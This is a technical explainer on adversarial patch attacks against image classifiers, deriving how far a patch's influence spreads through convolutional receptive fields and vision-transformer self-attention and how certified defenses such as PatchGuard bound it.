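# How far an adversarial patch's influence spreads in convolutional networks and vision transformers

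## What an adversarial patch is and what it means for its influence to spread

An adversarial patch is a contiguous region of an image whose pixels an attacker can set to any values to make an image classifier err. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 2% of an image of 224 by 224, a common input size for classifiers trained on ImageNet (a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes). A network computes many intermediate values between the pixels and the label, and the attacker's chances depend on which of them the patch can change. In a convolutional network, each value depends on one window of the image, so the patch can't change a value whose window doesn't overlap it. A vision transformer, the other main type of image classifier, normally mixes information from the whole image in its first layer, so the same patch can change almost every value from there on.

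Brown, Mané and colleagues introduced the attack in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They photographed a banana on a table, and VGG16, a convolutional network, labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, with the banana still in view, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They had made the sticker by adjusting its pixels step by step over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, so that a single design would work in new scenes.

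### The threat model

A threat model is a description of what an attacker may do. Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label, and $r$ for a grid of zeros and ones with zeros at the pixels of one region. If $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of regions open to the attacker, the images within the attacker's power form the set

$$\mathcal{A}(x)=\{\,r\odot x+(1-r)\odot x' \;:\; r\in\mathcal{R},\; x'\in[0,1]^{H\times W\times 3}\,\},$$

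where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel and $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the image. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATCHCURE*, write the model in essentially this form. Outside the region the image keeps its own pixels; inside, the attacker's content $x'$ replaces them. The attack succeeds if any image in the set receives a wrong label, whichever wrong label that is.

The region may lie anywhere, including on top of the object that gives the image its label. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) count $(m-n+1)^2$ positions for a square of side $n$ on an image of side $m$. The example has 37,249 positions, and at each one the attacker can choose 3,072 colour values. Chiang and colleagues also note that a defence against a square patch protects against any shape that fits inside it, because the attacker may leave part of the square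 unchanged.

Defenders usually assume that they know an upper bound on the patch's size but not its position. *PatchCleanser* (2021), a defense that later work often uses as a baseline, concentrates on one square patch at an unknown position and treats other rectangles and pairs of patches as extensions. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) still tests against single squares that cover 1%, 2% or 3% of an ImageNet image. Studies of attacks sometimes give the attacker less freedom. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) fixed the patch's position in advance, and patches covering 0.5% of the input still drove the accuracy of some vision transformers as low as 0%. An attack that succeeds at a fixed position would also succeed if the attacker could choose the position, but a defense that works at one fixed position may fail at others.

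Most research on adversarial examples uses a different model, in which the attacker may change every pixel but only slightly, for instance by no more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ per colour value. In the patch model, the attacker changes only a few pixels but, as *Concept-Based Masking* (2025) puts it, with no bound on the magnitude of the change. Researchers study this model partly because a person with a sticker or paint can alter one part of a scene much more easily than every pixel of a photograph. Spread matters for patches in particular because a patch may leave part of the network unaffected and still reliable, whereas changing every pixel alters the inputs to every internal value. The size of the unaffected part depends on the architecture.

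### How a convolutional network and a vision transformer reach a label

The basic component of a convolutional network is the filter, a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3. The network applies each filter, with the same weights, at every position of the image. It multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero. The outputs of the many filters at one position form a vector called a local feature, and the grid of these vectors is the feature map. Later layers repeat the operation on the previous layer's feature map, and some move their filters more than one position at a time, which shrinks the grid.

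Suppose the first layer has 3 by 3 filters that move one pixel at a time. The 32 by 32 patch can then change the output at 34 by 34 positions, about 2.3% of the map, and leaves the rest unchanged. Each further layer adds a margin around the affected area. A feature's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it, and its size depends on the filter sizes and steps of the layers below. ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network common in this literature, produces a final 7 by 7 grid of local features, each a vector of 2,048 numbers. Average pooling takes the mean of the 49 vectors. A linear classifier then computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the 2,048 averaged numbers plus a constant, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

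The vision transformer of Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, first cuts the image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels. They call these squares "patches", which are different from the attacker's patch. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 14 by 14, or 196, squares. A learned linear map turns each square into a vector, called a token, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the square's position. One extra token, the class token, doesn't represent any part of the image. It gathers information from the other tokens, and the classifier computes the label from its final state.

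Each layer of the transformer has two parts. One is a small network that processes every token separately and so moves nothing across the image. The other is self-attention, which does. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value, and the layer combines them as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of all tokens and $d_k$ is the length of a key. For a given token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with every key, a measure of how well the two match. Softmax exponentiates these numbers and divides each by their sum, which yields positive attention weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. A layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel with different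 matrices, and adds the combined result to the token it started from.

The 32 by 32 patch fills four squares of this grid if its edges line up with them, and otherwise overlaps as many as nine. Before the first self-attention, at most nine of the 196 image tokens can therefore differ from their clean state. Afterward, all of them can, as can the class token, because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, writing about training rather than security, note that locality is built into every layer of a convolutional network, whereas the self-attention layers of their model are global.

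### Local class scores

Average pooling followed by a linear classifier has a property on which many defenses rest. Let $h_1,\dots,h_N$ be the local features, $W$ the classifier's weights and $b$ its constants. Then the vector of class scores is

$$z=W\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_i\Big)+b=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Wh_i+b\big).$$

The left side averages the features and then classifies the average, while the right side classifies each position separately and then averages the scores. The two are equal by the distributive law, and *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) gives the proof in one line. The term $Wh_i+b$ is the local class score at position $i$, a vector with one entry per class. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) had already used the same decomposition to map the image regions that support a class.

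The right-hand side is more useful for analyzing a patch. If the patch can alter only some of the positions, the terms for the others stay fixed, and the whole change in $z$ comes from a known, limited part of the sum. This alone does not protect the prediction. If the correct class leads its nearest rival by 2 points in the average over 49 positions, an attacker who controls one position can overturn the lead by shifting the difference between the two classes there by more than 98 points. A shift that large would be conspicuous, but a plain average does not prevent it. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) examined the local scores of ResNet-50 under attack and found that patches tended to produce extremely large values for the wrong class. A defense therefore needs both a network that keeps the number of affected positions small and a rule for combining the local scores that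 limits how much a few of them can change the result.

The algebra also holds for a transformer that averages its final tokens and has a linear classifier. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, applies it to both families and notes that it is no longer exact when the classifier is nonlinear or the label comes from a class token. Even where it is exact, a "local" prediction may depend on other parts of the image. Karjauv measured how often, in ordinary ImageNet photographs, the correct class ranked first in at least one grid cell outside the box that marks the object. For Swin, a transformer whose attention works within shifting windows, this happened in 89.2% of images, but in only 35.8% once the object was blanked out. The figures for ResNet-50 were 34.5% and 28.7%. The experiment involved no attack, and Karjauv cautions that blanking out an object itself makes an image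 unnatural. Still, the large drop for Swin is consistent with evidence about the object having spread to tokens elsewhere in the image. A patch's influence may be able to spread in the same way.

### Reach, size of change, and outcome

In this field, "influence" can mean three things. Reach is the set of features that the patch can affect. It follows from the architecture, so it can be calculated without any images. The size of the change is how much the patch alters those features, which depends on the trained weights, the image and the patch's content. The outcome is whether the predicted label changes.

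Features beyond a patch's reach do not change, whatever the attacker does, but a feature within reach may also change very little. ResNet-50's receptive field is 483 by 483 pixels, larger than the image, so by reach alone a small patch could affect most of its final features. But *PatchGuard*, by Xiang and colleagues, adds that each feature depends exponentially more on the centre of its receptive field, and that a patch far from the centre has very little effect on it. The corresponding case in a transformer is an attention weight that is positive but close to zero.

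A large change to the features does not always alter the label. It may raise the score of the correct class, or the average may dilute it. It may also leave every class score unchanged. Each feature in ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers and there are 1,000 classes, so a feature can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without altering any score. A large distance between clean and attacked features therefore does not show that the label changed.

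A changed label also doesn't imply that the patch corrupted most of the network. The case study in *PatchGuard* attacked ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet images with patches covering 3% of the pixels. The attack raised the share of wrong local predictions, those made at individual positions, from 59.9% to 84.4%, an increase of 24.5 percentage points, and the network mislabelled 99.9% of the images. The error rate on clean images was presumably high because many positions lie over background. Counting wrong local predictions misses part of the damage, since one position with a very high score can outweigh dozens of correct ones.

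An unchanged label is even weaker evidence, because the attack may have been poor. Chiang and colleagues retested Local Gradient Smoothing, a defense that suppresses parts of an image where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, as they often do inside adversarial patches. Accuracy was 78% against 42 by 42 patches from an attack that ignored the defense, but fell to 14% when the attack took the smoothing step into account. Both tests allowed patches only in the corners of the image.

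### Clean and certified accuracy

That experience pushed researchers towards proofs. Two figures now describe a defended classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that it classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof shows that no patch of the stated size and shape can change the correct prediction. For a classifier $M$ the proof must establish, image by image, that

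$$M(x')=y\quad\text{for every } x'\in\mathcal{A}(x).$$

The statement applies to every image in $\mathcal{A}(x)$, regardless of how an attacker finds it. An attacker who knows the network's weights, the defense and the proof procedure can search the set much more effectively than one who does not, but cannot find a misclassified image if the set contains none. A certificate therefore also covers attackers who adapt to the defense and attack methods that nobody has yet invented. It does not cover images outside the set, such as those with a patch larger than the stated size or with a second patch when the proof allows for only one.

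Accuracy against the worst patch the threat model allows is the quantity of interest, and it lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under a particular attack. Chiang and colleagues explain that accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it, and certified accuracy is a lower bound, because an image without a proof may still be safe. For a vision transformer on ImageNet and a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, Lyu and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 84.5% and a certified accuracy of 75.5% in their own evaluation. On the 9% of images that make up the difference, the classifier is correct when there is no patch, but it is unknown whether some patch could change its answer.

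## Calculating how far a patch reaches in a convolutional network

A defender can calculate a patch's reach in a convolutional network from the filter widths and strides of its layers, before any training. Many certificates against patches are based on the number of features a patch can affect, so they are invalid if the calculation underestimates that number.

### From filter sizes to receptive fields

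Square filters behave the same way in both directions, so the calculation needs only one dimension. Suppose the filters of layer $\ell$ are $k_\ell$ positions wide and move $t_\ell$ positions at a time. Write $r_\ell$ for the width in pixels of the receptive field of a feature in layer $\ell$, and $s_\ell$ for the stride, the distance in pixels between the field centres of two neighbouring features. A pixel depends only on itself, so $r_0=s_0=1$, and each layer updates the two numbers:

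$$r_\ell=r_{\ell-1}+(k_\ell-1)\,s_{\ell-1},\qquad s_\ell=t_\ell\,s_{\ell-1}.$$

A filter of width $k_\ell$ reads $k_\ell$ neighbouring features of the layer below. The centres of the outermost two lie $(k_\ell-1)s_{\ell-1}$ pixels apart, and half a field extends beyond each centre, which gives the first equation. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, run the recursion backwards from the last layer and solve it. In the present notation their solution for a network of $L$ layers is

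$$r_L=1+\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(k_\ell-1)\prod_{i=1}^{\ell-1}t_i .$$

Five layers of 3 by 3 filters, three of which move two positions at a time, give the following values.

| Layer | Filter width | Step | Receptive field | Stride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 + 2 × 1 = 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 + 2 × 2 = 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 + 2 × 4 = 17 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 17 + 2 × 8 = 33 | 8 |

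The same filter widens the receptive field by 2 pixels in the first layer and 16 in the fifth, because neighboring features in the fifth layer's input are 8 pixels apart in the image. A layer's step doesn't affect its own receptive field, but it multiplies the number of pixels each later layer adds. Without the larger steps, the receptive field after five layers would be only 11 pixels wide.

The three BagNets also have field widths of 9, 17 and 33 pixels. Brendel and Bethge (2019) introduced these variants of ResNet-50 in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-Local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*. They replaced most of the 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which add nothing to the field because $k_\ell-1=0$, and changed a few steps.

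Other common layers fit the same recursion. A pooling layer counts as a filter of its own width, and an operation on single features, such as setting negative numbers to zero, counts as a filter of width 1. A dilated filter leaves gaps between the positions it reads. With $\alpha$ positions from one weight to the next, it spans $\alpha(k-1)+1$ positions, and that span replaces $k$. The calculated field may include pixels that go unused because a layer steps over them. Counting these pixels is safe for a defender because it can only make the reach look larger.

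Many networks also have branches. In a ResNet, a shortcut carries each block's input past its filters and adds it to their output. When all paths have the same stride and their fields share a centre, the field of the sum is the widest one. Araujo and colleagues show that otherwise its width can vary from one feature to the next. In their toy network, one output depends on six inputs and its neighbour on five. A bound for such a network has to cover the union of the fields for every feature.

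Padding, the border of zeros that many layers add around their input, doesn't change the width of a field, but shifts it. If layer $\ell$ adds $q_\ell$ positions on the left, the field of the final feature with index $i$, counting from zero, begins at pixel

$$u_i=i\,s_L-P,\qquad P=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}q_\ell\,s_{\ell-1},$$

and ends at $u_i+r_L-1$. Fields near the border extend past the image into the padding, where an attacker controls nothing.

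### The 483-pixel field of ResNet-50

ResNet-50 starts with filters 7 positions wide and a max-pooling layer 3 wide, both with a step of 2. After them the field is 11 pixels and the stride is 4. Four stages follow, with 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks. Each block applies a 1 by 1, a 3 by 3 and another 1 by 1 convolution, so only the middle one widens the field. The stride is 4 in the first stage and 8, 16 and 32 in the later ones. If the reduction in resolution comes before the first 3 by 3 filter of each later stage, the sum is

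$$1+\underbrace{6}_{7\times7}+\underbrace{2\cdot2}_{\text{pooling}}+\underbrace{3\cdot(2\cdot4)}_{\text{stage 1}}+\underbrace{4\cdot(2\cdot8)}_{\text{stage 2}}+\underbrace{6\cdot(2\cdot16)}_{\text{stage 3}}+\underbrace{3\cdot(2\cdot32)}_{\text{stage 4}}=483 .$$

The last two stages contain 9 of the 16 blocks and contribute 384 of the receptive field's 483 pixels of width. Araujo and colleagues report the same width from their software, with a stride of 32 and a total padding $P$ of 239. Along each side of the 7 × 7 final feature map, the first feature's receptive field therefore runs from pixel −239 to 243, and the last feature's runs from −47 to 435. Both ranges cover a 224-pixel image, which occupies positions 0 to 223. Every final feature therefore depends on every pixel, so even a one-pixel patch can affect all 49 features.

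The name "ResNet-50" is used for two slightly different layouts, which are described in the documentation of MMDetection, an open-source library for object detection. In one, the first 1 by 1 convolution of a stage has the step of 2, and in the other the 3 by 3 convolution has it. In the second layout, the first 3 by 3 filter of stages 2, 3 and 4 still reads the finer grid and adds only half as much to the receptive field, so the recursion gives 427 pixels instead of 483. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang and colleagues quote 483 but use a pretrained ResNet-50 from PyTorch's torchvision library, for which 427 is probably the right figure. The difference hardly matters for their argument, because with the usual symmetric padding, the first row and column of final features in the narrower version miss only a 10-pixel strip at the opposite edge, which is too narrow to contain a 32-pixel patch. For a certificate,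 however, the designer must calculate the field from the layers of the actual network, because models with the same name can have different fields.

### Counting the features a patch can corrupt

A defender needs to calculate in the other direction, from pixels to the features they can affect. Le and Borji (2017) call this set of features the projective field in *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons*. A patch's projective field is the set of features it corrupts, which are those whose receptive fields overlap the patch.

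Let the patch cover $p$ pixels along one side, from pixel $a$ to pixel $a+p-1$, and let a feature's field cover $r$ pixels starting at $u$. The two overlap exactly when the field starts no later than the patch's last pixel and ends no earlier than its first:

$$a-r+1\;\le\;u\;\le\;a+p-1 .$$

This range contains $p+r-1$ whole numbers. The fields of neighbouring features start $s$ pixels apart, so the most starting points that can fall in the range is

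$$n=\left\lceil\frac{p+r-1}{s}\right\rceil ,$$

where the brackets round up to a whole number. The attacker reaches this maximum by placing the patch so that the lowest number in the range is itself a starting point, which means that the patch's first pixel is the last pixel of some feature's field.

In the appendix to *PatchGuard*, Xiang and colleagues derive the same formula by finding the largest patch that touches $n$ fields but not $n+1$. This patch starts on the last pixel of one field and ends one pixel before the field $n$ places further on, so its width is $p=ns-r+1$. Solving for $n$ and rounding up gives the formula. In their illustration, fields are 3 pixels wide and start 4 pixels apart. With this spacing, a patch of 6 pixels can touch two fields and a patch of 7 can touch three.

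A square patch corrupts at most $n^2$ features, and a rectangular patch corrupts at most the product of the counts for its two sides. No count can exceed the number of features along the corresponding side of the map. The next table applies the formula to a 32 by 32 patch on a 224 by 224 image.

| Network | Receptive field $r$ | Stride $s$ | Features per side | Corruptible per side | Share of the map |
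|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 | 8 | 27 | 5 | 25 of 729, 3.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 | 8 | 26 | 6 | 36 of 676, 5.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 | 8 | 24 | 8 | 64 of 576, 11.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 483 | 32 | 7 | 7 | 49 of 49, 100% |

For ResNet-50 the formula yields 17, but there are only seven features along each side of the map. Xiang and colleagues state that the BagNets have a stride of 8 and that the map of BagNet-17 is 26 by 26 for a 224-pixel image and 22 by 22 for a 192-pixel one. Both sizes are consistent with every receptive field lying wholly inside the image, in which case a side of $m$ pixels has $\lfloor (m-r)/s\rfloor+1$ features. The same rule gives the sizes 27 and 24 for the other two BagNets. For these three networks, $p+r-1$ is 40, 48 and 64, all multiples of 8, so every patch of this size away from the border corrupts exactly the number of features in the table.

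The patch covers 2% of the pixels but can corrupt more than 10% of BagNet-33's features, because the receptive field adds a margin of $r-1$ pixels to the patch's width. A larger stride would not help much, because it reduces the total number of features along with the number corrupted, and the corrupted share stays close to the square of $(p+r-1)/(m-r+s)$. Assuming a smaller patch also has limited benefit for a defender, since the $r-1$ in the numerator remains. Even a one-pixel patch can corrupt a 5 × 5 block of BagNet-33's features, or 4.3% of the map.

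The formula also applies to networks assembled from separate classifiers. One of the models in *PatchGuard* classifies vertical strips 25 pixels wide, with one strip starting at every pixel column, so a 32-pixel patch can touch $32+25-1=56$ of them. The formula holds for intermediate layers too. *PATCHCURE* uses it to translate a region of the image into a region of an intermediate feature map, then runs the rest of the defense on that map.

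### How reach grows with depth

Applying the formula to ResNet-50 at successive depths shows where an ordinary convolutional network stops being local. The figures are for the layout with the 483-pixel receptive field and a 32 by 32 patch in its most damaging position.

| Output of | Receptive field | Stride | Features per side | Corruptible per side | Share of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
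| First convolution | 7 | 2 | 112 | 19 | 2.9% |
| Max pooling | 11 | 4 | 56 | 11 | 3.9% |
| Stage 1 | 35 | 4 | 56 | 17 | 9.2% |
| Stage 2 | 99 | 8 | 28 | 17 | 36.9% |
| Stage 3 | 291 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 100% |
| Stage 4 | 483 | 32 | 7 | 7 | 100% |

At the end of the first stage, more than 90% of the features are beyond the patch's reach. By the end of the second, after 7 of the 16 blocks, 63% are. Three blocks later, a patch near the centre of the image can reach every feature. Calling convolution local is therefore correct for a single layer and fairly accurate for the early part of ResNet-50, but false for the features from which the network computes its label.

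The patch's position matters during the transition. With symmetric padding, a patch in the top-left corner still can't affect the last two rows and columns of the stage 3 map, and it can't affect the whole map until stage 4. The effect of position is clearer in VGG-16, the network that Brown and colleagues fooled with their sticker. Araujo and colleagues list a receptive field of 212 pixels for its final feature map, so no feature there depends on the whole image. A 32-pixel patch at the centre can still affect all 49 features, because their receptive fields overlap in the middle of the image, but the same patch in a corner can affect only 16. Fully connected layers then combine the whole map, so every unit in them can depend on the patch wherever it is placed.

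Araujo and colleagues tabulate twelve networks, with receptive fields ranging from 195 pixels for AlexNet, from the early 2010s, to 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2, from 2016. All except AlexNet and VGG-16 have fields wider than 224 pixels. ImageNet accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of field width across the networks. The networks also differed in depth, width and training, and Araujo and colleagues call for experiments that vary filter sizes and steps directly before concluding that accuracy requires a wide field. The newest networks in the table date from 2017, but the recursion applies unchanged to later networks whose layers are all local.

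Wide receptive fields also have practical consequences in object detection, where a network locates each object as well as naming it. In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal (2021) extend the bound to detectors and cite earlier attacks in which a patch far from an object made the detector miss it. If all of a detector's receptive fields were narrow, such a patch could not affect the features over the object.

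These counts don't measure how strongly a patch affects each feature. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the pixels that appreciably affect a feature in a deep network fill only a fraction of its receptive field. A certificate can't rely on this finding without further proof, because an attacker may choose pixel values that make a normally weak connection matter.

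### Components that make a convolutional network global

The recursion assumes that every layer depends only on a window of the layer below. Several popular components break this assumption, some of them in a network's first block, and the list of filter sizes doesn't show this.

The squeeze-and-excitation block is the most common of these. It averages each channel, meaning one entry of the feature vectors, over all $N$ positions of the map, feeds the averages through a small network $g$, and multiplies every feature by the result:

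$$m_c=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}h_{i,c},\qquad h'_{i,c}=g_c(m)\,h_{i,c}.$$

A patch that changes $h$ at one position changes the average $m$, then the multiplier $g_c(m)$, and through it the features at all positions. EfficientNet, a widely used family of convolutional networks, has such a block in each of its main units, so a patch can affect every feature after the first unit. Its effect on distant features is limited because the multiplier lies between 0 and 1 and is the same at every position. The patch can weaken a channel far away but can't directly add new content there. A count of corrupted features is 100% despite this limit.

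Normalisation layers require a closer look, because similar names cover different calculations. They subtract a mean $\mu$ from each feature and divide by a standard deviation $\sigma$, then apply a learned scale and offset. What matters is where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from when the network classifies an image:

- Batch normalisation normally uses constants stored during training. Each feature then depends only on its own previous value, and the field stays the same, as Araujo and colleagues note. During training the layer computes the statistics from the current images, and its field is the whole input. The same happens at test time if someone leaves the network in training mode or recomputes the statistics to adapt it to new data.
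- Instance normalisation computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for each channel over all positions of the current image, and group normalisation does so for groups of channels. Both are global. An attacker who produces very large values under the patch inflates $\sigma$ and so shrinks the differences between features everywhere else.
- Layer normalisation can be either. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, applies it across the channels at a single position, which is local. Versions that also average over positions are global. ConvNeXt V2 adds a further step that rescales each channel by its overall size across the map, and this makes the network global from its first block.

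Global context modules are designed to gather information from the whole image. A typical one takes a weighted average of the features at all positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the features at every position. Unlike a squeeze-and-excitation multiplier, the added vector can introduce new content. Non-local blocks compute a separate weighted average for each position, which is a form of self-attention.

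Some pipelines subtract each image's mean from its pixels and divide by the image's standard deviation, so a patch changes the value of every pixel before the first layer. Subtracting fixed averages for the whole dataset, the usual practice with ImageNet, does not have this effect.

Average pooling at the end of the network also mixes all positions, but this doesn't affect the count because the defense processes the local features before or instead of that step.

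### Testing the calculation on the network itself

Comparing the network's features before and after replacing the pixels in one region of an image catches most of these mistakes. Every feature that differs should be among those the calculation predicts. For BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch that starts at row 96 and column 96, the receptive fields that overlap the patch start between pixels 80 and 127 in each direction. With a stride of 8 and no padding, only the features with indices 10 to 15 in each direction can change, which form a 6 by 6 block. If any feature outside this block changes, the calculation or the assumption of locality is wrong.

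The test should run the complete system, including any resizing and normalisation of the input, with the network in the mode used in deployment. It is more thorough if it covers several images, several kinds of patch content and every patch offset within one stride. On some hardware, rounding can produce tiny differences between runs on the same input, so a second run on the unchanged image provides a baseline.

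If changing a pixel makes no difference to a feature, the pixel may still be able to affect it. A layer that sets negative numbers to zero can hide a change, as can max pooling, which passes on only the largest value. Gradients can also miss a pixel's influence. Xiang and colleagues define a feature's receptive field as the pixels for which its gradient is not zero, but on a particular image the gradient may be zero even though a larger change to the same pixel would alter the feature.

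A modified copy of the network gives a more reliable test of how far the patch reaches through the filters. In this copy, all filter weights are the same positive number, all offsets are zero, average pooling replaces max pooling, and the normalisation layers and nonlinear functions are removed. The input is an image of zeros with ones under the patch. Because contributions cannot cancel, the patch can reach exactly those features that are non-zero. This test does not detect squeeze-and-excitation blocks, because multiplying a zero feature leaves it at zero, so it is best to run both tests.

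When images are resized before entering the network, the test needs to start from the original pixels. Xiang and colleagues enlarge CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 192 pixels a side by bicubic interpolation and scale the patch in proportion, so a 5-pixel patch becomes 30 pixels wide. For BagNet-17, the formula then gives 6 × 6, or 36, corrupted features. But bicubic interpolation computes each new pixel from four neighbouring original pixels along each axis. If the attacker changes the 5 pixels before the enlargement, the altered region is 48 pixels wide and can affect 8 × 8, or 64, features. A certificate calculated for the 30-pixel patch therefore covers an attacker who edits the enlarged image, but not one who edits the original.

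## Tracing a patch through self-attention

In a vision transformer with global attention, the first self-attention layer can spread the patch's influence to every token, so the previous section's formula is not useful. How much each token changes depends on the attention weights, which the patch can also alter.

### Reach after one layer

In the 483-pixel version of ResNet-50, 18 layers move information between positions. A 32 by 32 patch near the centre of the image first reaches every feature at the twelfth of these layers, and a patch in the top-left corner does so at the sixteenth. In a vision transformer, a patch in any position reaches every feature in one layer. The transformer's coarser grid doesn't explain the difference, because 3 by 3 filters that move one position at a time would still need 13 layers to carry a change from one corner of a 14 by 14 grid to the opposite corner.

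In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation and compared types of layer by the longest path between any two of $n$ positions. Global attention connects any two positions in one layer, however large $n$ is. Ordinary convolutions of width $k$ need about $n/k$ layers, and dilated ones about $\log_k n$. Vaswani and colleagues counted the short path as an advantage because it makes relations between distant words easier to learn, but an attacker's change travels along the same path.

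Windowed attention, as in Swin, confines the first layer's changes to the windows that the patch overlaps, and later layers widen the affected area. The patch's alignment with the token grid matters only before the first global attention layer. A 16 by 16 patch replaces one whole token if it lines up with the grid. If it doesn't, it replaces parts of up to four tokens and the attacker doesn't fully control any of them. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found such misaligned patches less effective. Hybrid models take their tokens from a convolutional feature map, so they can lose locality before any attention takes place. If the map is ResNet-50's final one, the patch can already affect all 49 tokens at that point.

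### The effect on a token outside the patch

Suppose the patch corrupts a single token $c$. In the first attention layer, any other token $i$ is still clean, so its query is the same as in the unattacked image. The keys and values of all tokens except $c$ are also unchanged. The attention score between the query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ is $e_{ij}=q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}$, so the only one of token $i$'s scores that changes is $e_{ic}$.

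Let $\alpha$ be the attention weight on the corrupted token after the attack. The other weights add up to $1-\alpha$. They keep their old proportions to one another, because their scores have not changed and softmax only divides the exponentials by a different total. The output of the attention head for token $i$ is therefore

$$o_i'=\alpha\,v_c'+(1-\alpha)\,m_i,\qquad m_i=\frac{\sum_{j\neq c}e^{e_{ij}}\,v_j}{\sum_{j\neq c}e^{e_{ij}}},$$

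where $v_c'$ is the corrupted value and $m_i$ the attention-weighted mean of all other values. The mean $m_i$ is identical in the clean and the attacked image. In the clean image the output was $o_i=\alpha_0v_c+(1-\alpha_0)m_i$, with $\alpha_0$ the original weight on token $c$. Subtracting gives

$$o_i'-o_i=\underbrace{\alpha_0\,(v_c'-v_c)}_{\text{through the value}}+\underbrace{(\alpha-\alpha_0)\,(v_c'-m_i)}_{\text{through the weight}}.$$

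If the attention weights stay fixed, only the term through the value remains. The attacker replaces the content of one token, and the head passes on a share $\alpha_0$ of the difference. The term through the weight appears when the patch also changes how strongly its key matches the query. A larger $\alpha$ adds more of the corrupted value and takes the same amount of weight away from the other tokens. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the head's output for the querying token approaches $v_c'$, and the rest of the image has almost no effect on it.

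The same equation covers a patch that corrupts several tokens. In that case $\alpha$ is the sum of their weights and $v_c'$ is the weighted mean of their values.

Several things limit the attacker's choice of key and value. Pixels must stay between 0 and 1, and the network adds to each token a position vector that the patch can't change. In the standard design that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, layer normalisation then rescales each token separately before self-attention. It brings all tokens to about the same length, then applies a learned scale and offset. Extreme pixels can therefore turn the token in a new direction but can't make it arbitrarily long.

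### How large a score the patch needs

An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 197 tokens, including the class token. Assume that a query's scores with the 196 clean tokens are all equal, and let $s$ be the amount by which its score with the corrupted token exceeds them. Softmax then gives

$$\alpha=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+196}=\frac{1}{1+196\,e^{-s}}.$$

| Score advantage $s$ | Weight $\alpha$ on the corrupted token | Weight left for the other 196 | Rate at which $\alpha$ rises per unit of $s$ |
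|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.005 |
| 2 | 3.6% | 96.4% | 0.035 |
| 5.3 | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 7 | 85% | 15% | 0.13 |
| 10 | 99% | 1% | 0.009 |

With no score advantage, the corrupted token gets the same small share of attention as any other. An advantage of about 5.3, the natural logarithm of 196, gives it as much weight as all the others combined, and an advantage of 10 leaves the others with about 1%. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, each additional point multiplies the token's odds against the rest by $e$, or about 2.7. The advantage needed to match the clean tokens therefore grows only with the logarithm of their number. At 384 by 384 pixels there are 576 other tokens, nearly three times as many, but the advantage needed for half the weight rises only from 5.3 to 6.4.

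A larger patch needs a smaller advantage per token. An aligned 32 by 32 patch corrupts four tokens, which together take half the attention weight if each has an advantage of 3.9.

An attacker can divert attention more easily when the clean tokens all have equal scores. If one clean token already scores 10 above the rest, the corrupted token must also score about 10 above them to get half the attention weight. A head that concentrates on the right object is therefore harder to divert than one that averages over the whole image.

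Whether a patch can get such scores depends on training. Vaswani and colleagues explain that if the entries of queries and keys were independent random numbers with variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d_k$, so they divide it by $\sqrt{d_k}$. The scaled scores would then have a standard deviation of 1, so an advantage of 5.3 would almost never arise by chance.

Gradients can mislead because, as the last column of the table shows, a small increase in a token's score barely changes its weight when the token has little weight or already dominates. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the part of the gradient that runs through the weights with the part that runs through the values. In six vision transformers, the median ratio of the weight part to the value part was between 0.03 and 0.08 in the first eight of the twelve layers, and it rose to between 0.10 and 0.47 in the last. Gradient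 methods therefore treat the weights as nearly constant in most layers, although a large enough change in the patch could take a token from almost no weight to nearly all of it.

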